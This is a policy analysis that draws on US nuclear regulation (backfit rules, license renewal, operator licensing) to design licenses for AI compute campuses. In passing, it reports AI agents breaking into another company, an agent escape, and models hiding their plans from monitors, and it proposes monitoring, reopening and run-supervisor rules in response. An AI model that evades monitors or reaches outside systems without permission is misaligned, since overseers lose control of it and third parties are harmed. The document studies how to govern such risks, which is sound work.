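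Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter would reduce the chance of a large radioactive release by 0.000005 a year at a plant with 30 years left to run. Such a release would give a million people 5 rem each, or 5 million person-rem. The filter would prevent an expected 0.000005 × 5,000,000 × 30 = 750 person-rem. The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, so the health benefit is about $3.9 million. If the filter cost $15 million, whether it was worth installing would depend on how much property damage it was likely to prevent.

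The tests do not apply in three cases:

- The plant has to change to comply with its license, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

In these cases the NRC must still document its reasons, but it can do so afterwards if it needs to act immediately. If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must require it whatever it costs. The agency may consider cost only when choosing between ways of achieving the same protection. The NRC added this distinction in 1988, after a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule that seemed to let the agency weigh costs when deciding what protection was adequate.

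The compliance exception does not cover every case in which the NRC decides that an earlier approval was wrong. In 2015 NRC staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that the agency had been wrong to approve part of their accident analysis in 2001 and 2004, and that the plants had to comply with the rules. The owner appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's top staff official agreed that this was a new interpretation rather than a failure to comply, so the exception did not apply. An AI agency with a similar exception could likewise be unable to use it after changing its mind about a monitoring method it had approved.

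The NRC can also approve an owner's request on the condition that the owner meets a new requirement it did not ask for, which the agency calls forward fitting. Since 2019, NRC policy has been that the condition must be directly connected to the request and essential to approving it. A developer that applies for an amendment every month would give the agency many chances to add requirements, so a backfit rule would protect an expanding company less than one that never changed anything. The prospect of new requirements could also discourage developers from applying.

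### What the NRC required after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders to US reactor owners. The first required portable pumps, generators and other equipment to keep fuel cool if a plant lost its normal power supplies for a long time. The second required reliable vents on reactors with containment buildings like those at Fukushima. The NRC justified both as necessary for adequate protection. The third required better gauges for the water level in pools of used fuel, and the commissioners exempted that order from the backfit rule.

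The Commission rejected other proposals. In 2012 NRC staff recommended adding filters to the vents, at about $15 million per reactor. Their calculations did not show that the benefits would exceed the costs, so they relied partly on benefits they could not quantify, such as an extra layer of protection. The Commission instead ordered vents that would still work after the fuel had melted, and in 2015 it decided not to require filters. In 2014 it declined to make owners move used fuel out of the pools sooner, largely because the calculated benefit was small.

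The NRC then made the first and third orders permanent in a rule published in 2019. A draft would have required plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several releases at once, as happened at Fukushima. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, a commenter objected that the agency had neither shown that this was necessary for adequate protection nor done the cost analysis required without such a showing. The NRC removed the requirement. The commissioners also voted 3–2 against making every plant protect its emergency equipment against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes, and left the agency to consider such protection plant by plant.

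The NRC acted on the most obvious danger despite the backfit rule, though its first orders took a year. The rule did make it harder to justify safeguards whose value the staff could not calculate, and an AI agency could not calculate the value of most safeguards it might want.

### The 2026 proposals

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. In response, the July proposal would make fairly small changes to the rules for certified designs and factory-built reactors. The NRC can currently change a certified design on any of seven grounds, one of which is to make plants more alike. The proposal would delete that ground and keep the other six, which include adequate protection and a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost.

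Before ordering a change at a single plant, the NRC must currently find special circumstances and consider whether they outweigh any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. The proposal would drop only the second requirement, which would make such orders slightly easier. Most of the rest of the proposal covers changes that owners want to make. For example, it would let them depart from more of a certified design without approval if the changes pass a test like the one in 10 CFR 50.59.

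According to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), a further proposal, in September, would update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants. A drafter who wants to copy the backfit rule should therefore check whether it has changed.

### Three ways to reopen a compute license

The case for a backfit rule is that a company will not spend $50 billion on a campus if the government can change the license conditions whenever it likes. But agents at OpenAI went from leaving notes on a package server in May 2026 to breaking into another company in July, so a license written in April could have been out of date by summer.

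Suppose the campus's developer runs monitored agents on half of the accelerators, and the monitoring uses one hall's worth of computing. Researchers then discover that new models can hide their plans from the monitor, and the agency wants the developer to double its monitoring. The extra monitoring would take up a second hall, which costs $115 million a month, or about $1.4 billion a year.

| Approach | How the agency gets the extra monitoring | Who gains | Who loses |
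|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backfit rule | Proves that it is worth $1.4 billion a year, or necessary for adequate protection | Existing license holders and their lenders | The public, if the danger is real but hard to measure; newcomers, who face the latest rules while older rivals keep the old ones |
| Scheduled reopening | Waits for the next review date, then changes the condition | Lenders, who know when the terms may change; the agency, which can plan its work | The public between dates; a company that bought equipment just before one |
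| Outside standard | Waits for the standard's authors to update it | The public, if the authors act quickly; companies that help write it | Small developers and landlords, who have little say; lenders, who cannot predict the cost |

Under a strong backfit rule, the agency would have to weigh that cost against a benefit nobody can calculate. If an escape by AI agents could do $1 trillion of damage, the monitoring would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of an escape by 0.14 percentage points. No test could detect such a small change, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, and a backfit rule puts that burden on the agency.

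The agency could invoke the adequate-protection exception. The NRC presumes that a reactor meeting all its requirements is adequately protected, which limits its use of this exception. An AI agency would have few requirements in place at first, so it could call almost anything necessary for adequate protection. Lenders would then have little protection against new requirements. If a court interpreted the exception narrowly, however, the agency could do very little.

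**Scheduled reopening** would let the agency reconsider listed conditions on set dates without a cost test. Between those dates, it could act only in an emergency. US hydroelectric dam licenses can last 50 years, but they usually contain a similar clause, without fixed dates, that lets the regulator require changes to protect fish and wildlife after notice and a chance for a hearing.

The date could depend on use, as it does for Oconee's curves. Monitoring conditions valid for 10^28 training operations would last about 231 days if the whole campus were training, and longer if it trained less. Since small runs can also produce dangerous models, the license should also set a maximum period, perhaps six months.

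The statute also has to settle what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the old conditions continue, an overworked agency leaves them in place indefinitely. If they expire, either the campus has to stop or the developer can run it without conditions. Losing the conditions altogether is a known risk of expiry dates. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC and other energy agencies to make many regulations expire unless the agency extends them, and NRC (2025) proposed a rule in response. For a compute license, it would be better to keep the old conditions in force but forbid larger runs and additional agents until the agency finished.

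A license could require the developer to follow an outside standard, for example the current edition of a monitoring standard. The NRC does something similar with engineering codes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Reactor owners have traditionally had to move their inspection programs to a newer edition every ten years, and the NRC does not treat those routine updates as backfits. But the NRC reviews each edition before it becomes binding, because federal agencies can generally adopt only a specific edition of an outside standard. An AI statute might allow automatic updates, though this would give whoever writes the standard power over every license.

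OpenAI's September guidelines on training could be a first draft of such a standard. The companies that know most about monitoring would probably write the later editions, and they would have an interest in rules that suited their own systems. When competition became fierce, they could also weaken the standard, and with it the licenses, without any hearing. The agency should therefore have to approve any edition that relaxes a requirement, while stricter editions could take effect automatically after a few months. A developer that could not meet a new edition could propose an alternative, as reactor owners can.

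A license can use all three approaches for different conditions. Fences, secure rooms and cable routes are expensive to rebuild, and knowledge about them changes slowly, so they should have backfit protection for at least the four-year life of the chips. Settings for firewalls and access controls could follow an outside standard. The regulator should reopen conditions on monitoring, agents and evaluations at scheduled intervals, because knowledge about them changes fastest.

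The agency would still need the power to order an immediate change whenever it found a serious danger. It would not have to apply a cost test, but it would have to justify the order in writing within, say, 30 days. To reassure lenders, the statute could cap what the agency may demand at a scheduled reopening. If the cap were 5 percent of the campus's computing capacity, or half a hall, the agency could order half of the extra monitoring at the next reopening and would have to justify the rest under the backfit test.

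## Setting the license term and renewal

A scheduled reopening changes some of a license's conditions while the license stays in force. A reactor license also has an end date, after which the owner may not run the plant unless the NRC renews the license. The example campus's buildings will outlast its first chips by decades, so whoever drafts a compute license has to decide whether it needs an end date too, and what should determine that date.

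### Why reactor licenses run for 40 years

The Atomic Energy Act caps a commercial reactor license at 40 years and allows renewal. The NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation* traces this arrangement to the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licenses for several years and could renew them if they kept to their charters. Congress chose 40 years for reactors because utilities typically took that long to pay off a power plant through customers' bills, not for engineering reasons. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* cites economic and antitrust considerations, but adds that the choice may have led engineers to design some parts for a 40-year life.

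Antitrust now has little to do with renewal. In 1993 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC need not do an antitrust review before renewing a license, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993). A congressional report had exempted applications to "extend or 'review'" a license, and the court thought "review" was probably a typing error for "renew".

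The financial reason also applies to data centers, but it supports a much shorter term. At the prices given earlier, computing equipment accounts for $35 billion of the example campus's $50 billion cost, and the operator replaces it every four years.

Congress could also let the agency choose the license term. Neither statute nor NRC regulation sets a term for plants that make reactor fuel, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Grants First Ever 40-Year Nuclear Facility License Renewal*. The NRC limited terms for these plants to 20 years until 2006, when the commissioners authorized longer ones. An AI agency will know far more about sensible terms after a few years of licensing than Congress does now, so the statute should set only a maximum.

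### What the NRC reviews at renewal

Part 54 of the NRC's rules, issued in 1991, governs renewal. The NRC assumes that its everyday oversight already keeps a running plant safe, so the renewal review only has to deal with aging. The NRC describes renewal as "not a re-review", and the plant doesn't have to meet the latest standards.

The review covers long-lived parts that work without moving, such as the reactor vessel and the containment building. It leaves out pumps and other moving parts because routine tests show when they are wearing out. The owner lists the covered parts, explains how it will find and manage aging in each, and rechecks any calculation that assumed a 40-year life. NRC teams then visit the plant to check that its aging-management programs are ready.

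By this reasoning, the accelerators at the example campus would need little attention at renewal. Most failures interrupt the work, so someone notices, and the operator replaces the chips anyway. Access controls deteriorate slowly and are less likely to be noticed. For example, a firewall exception for a contractor who left two years ago doesn't interrupt any work, so nobody has a reason to look at it. A renewal review should concentrate on problems like this.

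Each renewal can currently extend a license by up to 20 years, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. In April 2026 the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California received the 99th and 100th renewed licenses, according to NRC (2026). A second renewal allows a reactor to run for 80 years. World Nuclear News' *US NRC clears St Lucie 1 and 2 for 80-years operation* lists 20 reactors that had this permission by January, and the NRC has since granted it to five more, at St. Lucie, Robinson and Hatch.

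Review times vary widely. The NRC has traditionally planned on 18 months for a review without a hearing. World Nuclear News' *US plant cleared for extended operation in record time* reports that Robinson, in South Carolina, got its second renewal within 12 months of the NRC accepting its application, the first renewal under the new federal deadlines. Exchange Monitor (2026) contrasts Robinson with St. Lucie, in Florida, which applied in August 2021 and waited until 2026. The NRC finished St. Lucie's safety evaluation in September 2023 but did not finish the environmental review until March 2026. In 2022 the commissioners decided that the agency's general environmental study did not cover second renewals, which delayed several plants' renewals.

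An owner that applies to renew a reactor's license at least five years before it expires can keep running the reactor until the NRC decides. Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, missed that deadline because it had planned to close the plant. According to the NRC's *Record of Decision*, the agency granted an exemption in March 2023 that let the company apply by the end of that year. The plant's two licenses were due to expire in November 2024 and August 2025. The reactors kept running, and the NRC renewed the licenses 17 months after the first was due to expire.

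A compute license with an end date would need a similar rule, or an agency's backlog could close a $50 billion campus. The holder of a four-year license cannot apply five years before it expires, so a six-month notice period is more realistic. As with an overdue reopening, the developer should not be able to start larger runs or add agents while it waits for a decision.

### The proposal for 40-year renewals

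The July 2026 proposal to revise the NRC's licensing rules would let each renewal last up to 40 years. The NRC says it originally chose 20 years so that it could check and, if necessary, revise its understanding of how plants age. It now says owners are finding and fixing aging problems in time, and that it has found no fundamental gaps they could not deal with.

A renewed license now replaces the old one immediately and includes any years left on it. A plant with 10 years left that gets a 20-year extension therefore has a 30-year license, which is legal. A 40-year extension would give it a 50-year license, which exceeds the limit in the Act. Under the change, the NRC would instead issue a separate license that starts when the old one ends. Because that could be many years later, the owner would have to bring the new license up to date before it took effect.

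A plant between its 40th and 60th years could get permission to run for a total of 100 years, and one between its 60th and 80th for 120. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has described 100 years of operation as an eventual result, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The agency wrote its current guidance on aging for plants up to 80 years old. No US power reactor has reached 60, so the good record the NRC cites is little evidence of how plants would perform in the decades that the longest renewals would cover.

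The proposal would also let owners apply for renewal at any time during their current license. They now have to wait until 20 years or less remain, unless they get an exemption. In principle, the owner of a new plant could get its second 40 years soon after opening, before the plant had aged. The NRC responds that similar plants provide evidence of how a new one will age and that inspections continue after renewal. That argument is reasonable for familiar designs but weaker for new reactors that use unusual materials, and the agency would expect those applicants to explain how they will deal with the uncertainty.

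NRC staff said at a public meeting in August that they still aim to review renewals within a year, and that the owner of a small reactor could request a license term shorter than 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The agency expects to publish the final rule in December. State attorneys general objected, in comments posted by the California Attorney General's Office (2026), that the pace of the year's rulemaking was overwhelming and that the NRC was already revising Part 53 about four months after adding it to its regulations.

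### Reviewing the plant every ten years

Britain's nuclear site licenses have no expiry date. Instead, a standard license condition requires the operator to review the plant's safety periodically, in practice every ten years, and to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that the plant can keep operating safely. The IAEA recommends the same interval in its guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The guide divides the review into 14 subjects, including the plant's physical condition, its accident analysis, lessons from other plants, staffing and safety culture.

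The biggest difference from Part 54 is that the operator compares the plant with current standards. It doesn't have to rebuild an old plant to match a new one, but it must make improvements that are "reasonably practicable". In British law this means the operator can refuse an improvement only if the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The $15 million filter in the earlier backfit example would probably fail the NRC's cost test, but a British operator could well have to install it.

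France also uses ten-year reviews. In 2011 its regulator let the older of the two reactors at Fessenheim continue for another decade only if the owner thickened the concrete floor beneath it, which would slow molten fuel from melting through into the ground. The owner did so. A US renewal review could not normally have required this, because the floor was thin by modern standards but had not aged badly.

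A regulator can still limit a reactor to short periods of operation when its license has no end date. A reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland shut down in March 2018, and inspectors found more cracks than expected in its graphite core. ONR let it restart in August 2020, but only for about six months' worth of operation, measured by the energy its fuel produced. The owner closed the plant in January 2022.

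The NRC argues against adopting periodic reviews on the grounds that it inspects plants constantly and can require changes at any time. This is partly convincing, since ten years between reviews is a long time to leave a serious problem. But San Onofre's safety report went badly out of date despite those inspections, and someone reviewing the whole plant against its documents would have had a good chance of noticing.

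Under an NRC rule that took effect in January 2025, most research reactor licenses no longer expire, but the reactors' owners must update their safety analysis reports every five years. In a study of how it renewed these licenses, the NRC had identified the lack of regular updates as one of four weaknesses.

### How long accelerators last

An accelerator can stop being useful because it breaks or because newer chips make it uneconomical.

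Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides the best public data on breakage, from 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' main memory another 72. If each of these 220 faults had occurred in a different chip, the rate would be about 9 percent of chips a year, or roughly 45,000 faults a year (125 a day) at the example campus. The rate of permanent failure is lower, because some faults clear after a restart or repair. Six interruptions came from chips that had silently produced wrong answers, so not every failure is as obvious as the NRC's reasoning about moving parts would suggest.

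A widely repeated estimate that heavily used data-center GPUs last one to three years comes from an unnamed Google engineer, quoted secondhand in 2024. It is hard to reconcile with how long companies have kept their chips. Microsoft's cloud service retired its Nvidia P100 chips in 2023, about seven years after Nvidia launched them. In 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said the company's own chips from seven and eight years earlier were still fully in use.

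Most chips therefore seem able to last longer than four years, but it is harder to say whether they are worth running for that long. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so their public accounts include an estimate of that period. The table shows these estimates from filings up to 2025, for servers in general, because none of the big cloud companies publishes a separate figure for accelerators.

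| Company | Useful life of servers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | Cut from 6 for some in January 2025 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of its equipment's useful life and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta expected its change to reduce its 2025 costs by about $2.9 billion. For the example campus, writing off $35 billion of equipment over six years instead of four would cut the yearly cost from $8.75 billion to $5.8 billion without any change in the chips. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to choose the longer period.

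In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the chips' useful life was two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years based on experience, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, and Nvidia gains if buyers expect its chips to last.

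The argument depends partly on how quickly chips improve. In 2024, Nvidia went from releasing a new data-center chip design about every two years to releasing one every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that same year that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was improving by about 40 percent annually. At that rate, chips bought four years later would do about 3.8 times as much work with the same electricity (1.4⁴ ≈ 3.84).

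A campus that cannot get more power must remove an old accelerator to install a new one. New equipment that uses the same 2 kilowatts costs $70,000, or $17,500 a year over four years. If it would earn $20,000 a year, the old accelerator earns about $5,200, because the new equipment does 3.8 times as much work. Replacement would then add $14,800 a year in income, less than the $17,500 cost, so the owner keeps the old accelerator. If the new equipment would earn $30,000 a year, replacement would add $22,200, more than the cost. An owner with spare power would keep the old accelerator in either case, as long as it earned more than its electricity cost.

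Five or six years is therefore realistic if computing gets cheap or the owner has spare power, but too long if computing stays expensive and the site is short of power. Because this estimate depends on future prices, it is a poor basis for setting a date in a safety license.

The buildings are much easier to plan for, and a 40-year license would suit them and the power supply quite well. Amazon depreciates buildings over up to 40 years and heavy equipment over ten. Large transformers can also last for decades, though backup batteries need replacing sooner.

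### Ten sets of chips under one license

A 40-year license for the example campus would cover ten sets of chips, the original and nine replacements. If each set costs $35 billion, the operator would spend $350 billion on computing equipment, compared with $15 billion for the buildings and power systems.

Replacing the chips once at Epoch AI's rate would raise the campus from 5 × 10²⁰ training operations a second to about 1.9 × 10²¹, with no change in its electricity use. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 14 hours instead of 56. If the chips lasted six years, they would be replaced less often, but each replacement would multiply capacity by about 7.5.

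If all nine replacements brought the same improvement, the final campus would have about 180,000 times the computing capacity of the first. If each replacement only doubled capacity, the multiple would be 512. Chipmakers may run into physical limits long before then, so neither figure is a forecast. But when the agency issued the license, it would be unable to estimate the facility's eventual capacity to within a factor of 100. Reactor licenses avoid this problem because the owner needs approval to raise the plant's power.

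### Three kinds of term

| Option | What triggers a full review | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed four-year term | The end date | Permission ends unless the operator makes its case again | Shorter than the period over which many companies pay for chips |
| Term for each chip generation | Installing new chips | Review comes when capacity rises | Halls fall out of step, and old chips escape review |
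| Open-ended license with periodic review | A date every two years | Lenders have no expiry date to fear, and standards can rise | Relies on the agency to act |

The best feature of a fixed license term is that it puts the burden on the operator to get the license renewed. If the agency does nothing, the license expires at the end of its term, unless a rule like the one applied to Diablo Canyon keeps it in effect.

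But an operator that writes off its chips over six years would still have a third of their cost, about $11.7 billion, on its books after four years. Lenders would want repayment before the license ended or charge more for the risk. Agencies also find it hard to refuse a renewal, and the NRC has never refused one for a power reactor after a full review. Closing a campus for a weakness that the operator could fix in a month would clearly be excessive.

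A license term tied to each chip generation would be hard to administer and could delay reviews. An operator that replaced a quarter of its chips each year with the newest model would soon have four generations on site, each with its own end date. Chipmakers also sell improved versions within a generation, and someone would have to decide which count as new. An operator could postpone its review by keeping old chips, even if its security had become outdated and its tenant was training much more dangerous models on them. The test for changes already requires approval before the first hall gets a new generation, so there is little need to end the license then too.

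An open-ended license with periodic review would suit the facility operator best. Each review would compare the whole campus, including walls, barriers, access lists and records, with current standards. The operator would have to make improvements unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to their benefit, subject to the protection already suggested for fences, secure rooms and cable routes.

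Ten years between reviews would be far too long, because the operator would have replaced every chip twice. A rough way to choose an interval is to count major changes. US reactor owners do about five full 50.59 evaluations a year, or 50 in ten years. At two amendment requests a month, the operator and developer at the example campus would file 48 in two years. A two-year interval would therefore allow about as many major changes between reviews as ten years does at a reactor, although data center amendments and 50.59 evaluations aren't really equivalent.

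The option depends on the agency being willing to act on what it finds. The statute could help by requiring the agency to publish a decision after each review. If the operator's review was late or inadequate, the campus would lose its permission for frontier work but could keep serving ordinary customers. An agency might actually impose this penalty, because the operator would keep most of its income.

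### Whether hardware age is the right clock

Hardware age somewhat affects safety because manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for old equipment. An unpatched firewall is more dangerous than an old accelerator, so the license should require the operator to replace any network barrier equipment before its updates end.

The age of the hardware is a very poor guide to the models running on it. OpenAI released at least six major models in 2025, from GPT-4.5 in February to GPT-5.2 in December. At that pace, a campus serving one developer would run about 24 models during the life of a single set of chips. None of the causes OpenAI found for the Hugging Face break-in involved the age of the chips.

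The NRC's proposal for early site permits takes a better approach. The permits would no longer expire, but their findings on matters such as earthquakes, weather and nearby population would remain settled for only 20 years. After that, a company that wanted to build on the site would have to update them. The permit holder could choose when to do so, so it would not have to pay for new studies while the site was unused.

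A compute license could work the same way with much shorter periods. The operator's attack tests on a network barrier might remain valid as evidence for a year, or until the barrier changed. A developer's safety case might cover one model, up to a stated number of agents and training operations, for no more than six months. If the evidence expired, the permission that relied on it would lapse, but the rest of the license would stay in force. The operator of a hall that served only ordinary customers could let the evidence for frontier work expire and renew it when a developer wanted the space.

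Giving each model its own six-month term would be more work for the agency than setting a single expiry date for each campus, because it would have to track dozens of dates at each one. Developers would also want to keep using a model after its term ended, since customers build products around models and dislike losing them. If a model had not changed, its developer could get an extension without a new safety case by repeating the main tests and reporting any incidents. Deciding which tests to repeat would be difficult, because a model with the same weights can become more dangerous when people find better ways to use it or connect it to new tools.

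## Licensing the people who launch training runs

A license can require a developer to block its agents' tools within 15 minutes of a monitoring failure, but somebody on duty has to notice the failure and be willing to act. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC licenses the individuals who do this job at a reactor as well as the company that owns the plant. A mistake at the controls can cause an accident within seconds. In January 1961, a crew member at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that was outside the licensing system, pulled a control rod out too far by hand, and the power surge killed all three men on duty.

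### How the NRC licenses reactor operators

Part 55 of the NRC's rules creates two kinds of license. A reactor operator may work the controls, meaning the equipment that directly changes the chain reaction or the reactor's power. A senior reactor operator may also direct other operators. Trainees may work the controls only when a licensed person is present and directing them.

Under the NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, nobody can apply for a reactor operator's license independently. The applicant's employer must request the exam, certify that the applicant has finished its training program, and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or chain reaction, at the plant or on a simulator of it. A physician must examine each applicant, and then each licensed operator every two years.

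The written exam for reactor operators has 75 multiple-choice questions on subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Senior applicants answer another 25 on topics such as the reasons for the operating limits and how to choose a procedure in an emergency. The pass mark is 80 percent, and senior applicants must also score 70 percent on those 25 questions, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*.

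Applicants also take an operating test. An examiner walks through the plant with the applicant, then watches the applicant and a crew respond to faults on the simulator. Before the test, examiners choose "critical tasks", such as isolating a steam generator with a broken tube, and decide what counts as failing each one.

Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.1 percent of applicants passed the exam, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024). The operating test alone had a pass rate of 99.7 percent. Employers send only people they have trained and expect to pass, so these rates don't show that the exam is easy. But the NRC audited 14 of the operating tests and found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. Three tests had time limits with no clear basis.

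A license covers one plant. It lasts six years and ends early if the holder leaves the company. Holders must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Holders retrain continuously, with an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. The rule lists 27 maneuvers and malfunctions to practice where they apply to the plant. Holders practice 12 every year, including a shutdown, a loss of cooling water and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years.

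### What the license allows

An NRC rule forbids a plant's owner to let anyone without a license work the controls. It also requires a plant with one reactor to have at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on each shift while it runs. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls.

In an emergency, the crew may depart from a license condition or an operating limit if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly protect it as well. A senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the owner must tell the NRC within an hour.

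Operators also have some protection against commercial pressure. Industry standards that the NRC endorses give the person at the controls authority to shut down a reactor that seems unsafe, and federal law forbids owners from punishing staff for raising safety concerns. The crew rule probably helps too, because a company that fired half its senior operators could not run the plant, and training replacements would take more than a year.

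Part 53 relaxes this system for reactors that would stay safe in an accident without human action. Generally licensed reactor operators may run these plants, even remotely. They must meet training and exam requirements, but the NRC does not expect them to have a significant safety role, according to Morgan Lewis. Each plant's NRC-approved staffing plan sets the number of people on shift, according to the eCFR text. A separate NRC proposal from June 2026 would cut the annual rate of random drug and alcohol testing from 50 to 25 percent for plant employees outside critical safety and security jobs, according to Pillsbury.

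### What Three Mile Island changed

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The instruments seemed to show plenty of water, and the crew had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated.

The operators at Three Mile Island held NRC licenses. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident found that the plant's training met NRC standards and that its license candidates had scored above the national average. But their training simulator was not programmed to reproduce such an accident. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, and the crew there also cut back the cooling water at first, but no warning about this had reached the Three Mile Island operators.

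In 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark on its reactor operator exam from 70 to 80 percent and added questions on heat and fluid flow. It also required an engineer on each shift to advise the crew. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to write rules on operator training, including simulator tests, and in 1987 the agency rewrote Part 55, its operator licensing rules.

The change to emergency procedures may have mattered more than any of this. Under the old procedures, crews were generally expected to identify the accident before responding to it. Under the new ones, they were to restore basic functions, such as cooling the core, even if they did not yet know what had gone wrong.

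### Who would need a license at a campus

A drafter could license the engineer who starts a training run, the person who approves it, or the shift that watches it.

Starting a training run takes one command and rarely needs much judgment, unlike starting a reactor, which is skilled and dangerous work. A model's dangerous behavior may appear weeks later. A large developer may start hundreds of small runs a day, so if the agency licensed the engineers who start them, it would have to examine most of the research staff.

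The person who approves a run has to decide whether its size, its rewards and the agents' tools fit the safety case. This is usually a senior manager who is also responsible for the schedule and probably won't be on duty if an alarm goes off at night. British banking rules are a better model for this job than Part 55. British regulators must approve a bank's senior managers, who each have a written statement of their responsibilities and can face personal penalties for neglecting them.

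The staff who monitor a training run are the closest match to a reactor crew, and OpenAI's incidents suggest that licensing them would help most. Better training might have helped the on-call staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert, and a clear duty to stop the run would have helped the person who reviewed the September 20 alert.

### A run supervisor for the example campus

Suppose the developer at the example campus must have a licensed run supervisor on duty whenever agents are using tools or a run of more than 10^26 operations is under way. The supervisor would work for the developer, because the developer's staff can see what the agents are doing. The facility operator would have to disconnect a hall whenever the supervisor asked.

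| Situation | What the supervisor may do | Check on the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to start a run that the license covers | Sign for it, or refuse if the approved safety case does not cover it | Gives written reasons for a refusal |
| An alert suggests unauthorized activity | Pause the run, block tools or have a hall disconnected, without asking anyone | Explains the decision in writing within a day |
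| Managers want to restart a paused run | Refuse | A second supervisor from another team can overrule the refusal in writing, with a copy to the agency |
| An emergency makes a license limit harmful | Depart from the limit, for example by keeping defensive agents running during a monitoring outage | Tells the agency within an hour |

A second supervisor could not restart a run after an event that requires the agency's approval, such as an agent reaching an outside system.

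Pausing five halls costs nearly $800,000 an hour. A supervisor who earns $300,000 a year would know that an hour's pause costs more than twice that salary. The license should forbid the developer from tying a supervisor's pay to the progress of a run. It should also require the developer to tell the agency within a day of reassigning or dismissing a supervisor. Supervisors with this protection might pause too often, but one needless hour a week would take up only 0.6 percent of a run's time.

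Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,800 hours each. The developer would need about 12 people to fill two posts and leave time for training. If each cost $500,000 a year, together they would cost $6 million a year, less than idling five halls for eight hours.

Crew size should depend on how many alerts the crew has to handle. The 20,000 agents in the earlier monitoring outage would take 57.6 million actions in an eight-hour shift. A monitor that flagged one action in a million would produce an alert about every eight minutes. With 200,000 agents, it would produce one every 50 seconds, too many for two people to investigate properly.

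Operators can also lose attention on quiet shifts. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that licensed operators had slept on duty. An exam can't test whether someone will stay alert on an uneventful night, so the agency would need to run surprise drills.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a much broader proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024). She argues that many AI harms come from engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to, and she wants to make AI engineering a profession like medicine. Engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products, would write technical standards together, and would discipline one another.

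A doctor who changes jobs keeps their medical license, but a reactor operator who leaves the company loses theirs. A portable license would make it easier for a run supervisor to defy a manager, because a supervisor who lost the job could use the license elsewhere. But a supervisor licensed for any AI system might know little about the one they are supervising. The agency could issue a portable license and require a separate test for each developer's systems.

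Computing societies and lawyers have objected to similar ideas. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi doubts that courts should treat AI developers as professionals yet. For now he favors strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

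The council that writes engineering exams for US state licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few jobs required the license, so engineers had little reason to get one. This is weak evidence against Sharma's proposal, because she wants to make licenses mandatory.

The objections are strongest against licensing a whole occupation. AI engineering has no settled body of knowledge to test applicants on, and a broad license would shut out capable people who learned outside universities. These problems are smaller when the license covers only the people with authority to stop a run, perhaps a dozen at each developer. But licensing these supervisors would do little about Sharma's main concern, because a supervisor who checks a run against its safety case has no say in what products the company builds.

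### Practicing for accidents that nobody has seen

Reactor operators practice from a list of known malfunctions because engineers have spent decades studying how plants fail. Nobody has such a list for AI training. The Hugging Face break-in and the September escape are among the few events that a developer has described in enough detail to turn into an exercise.

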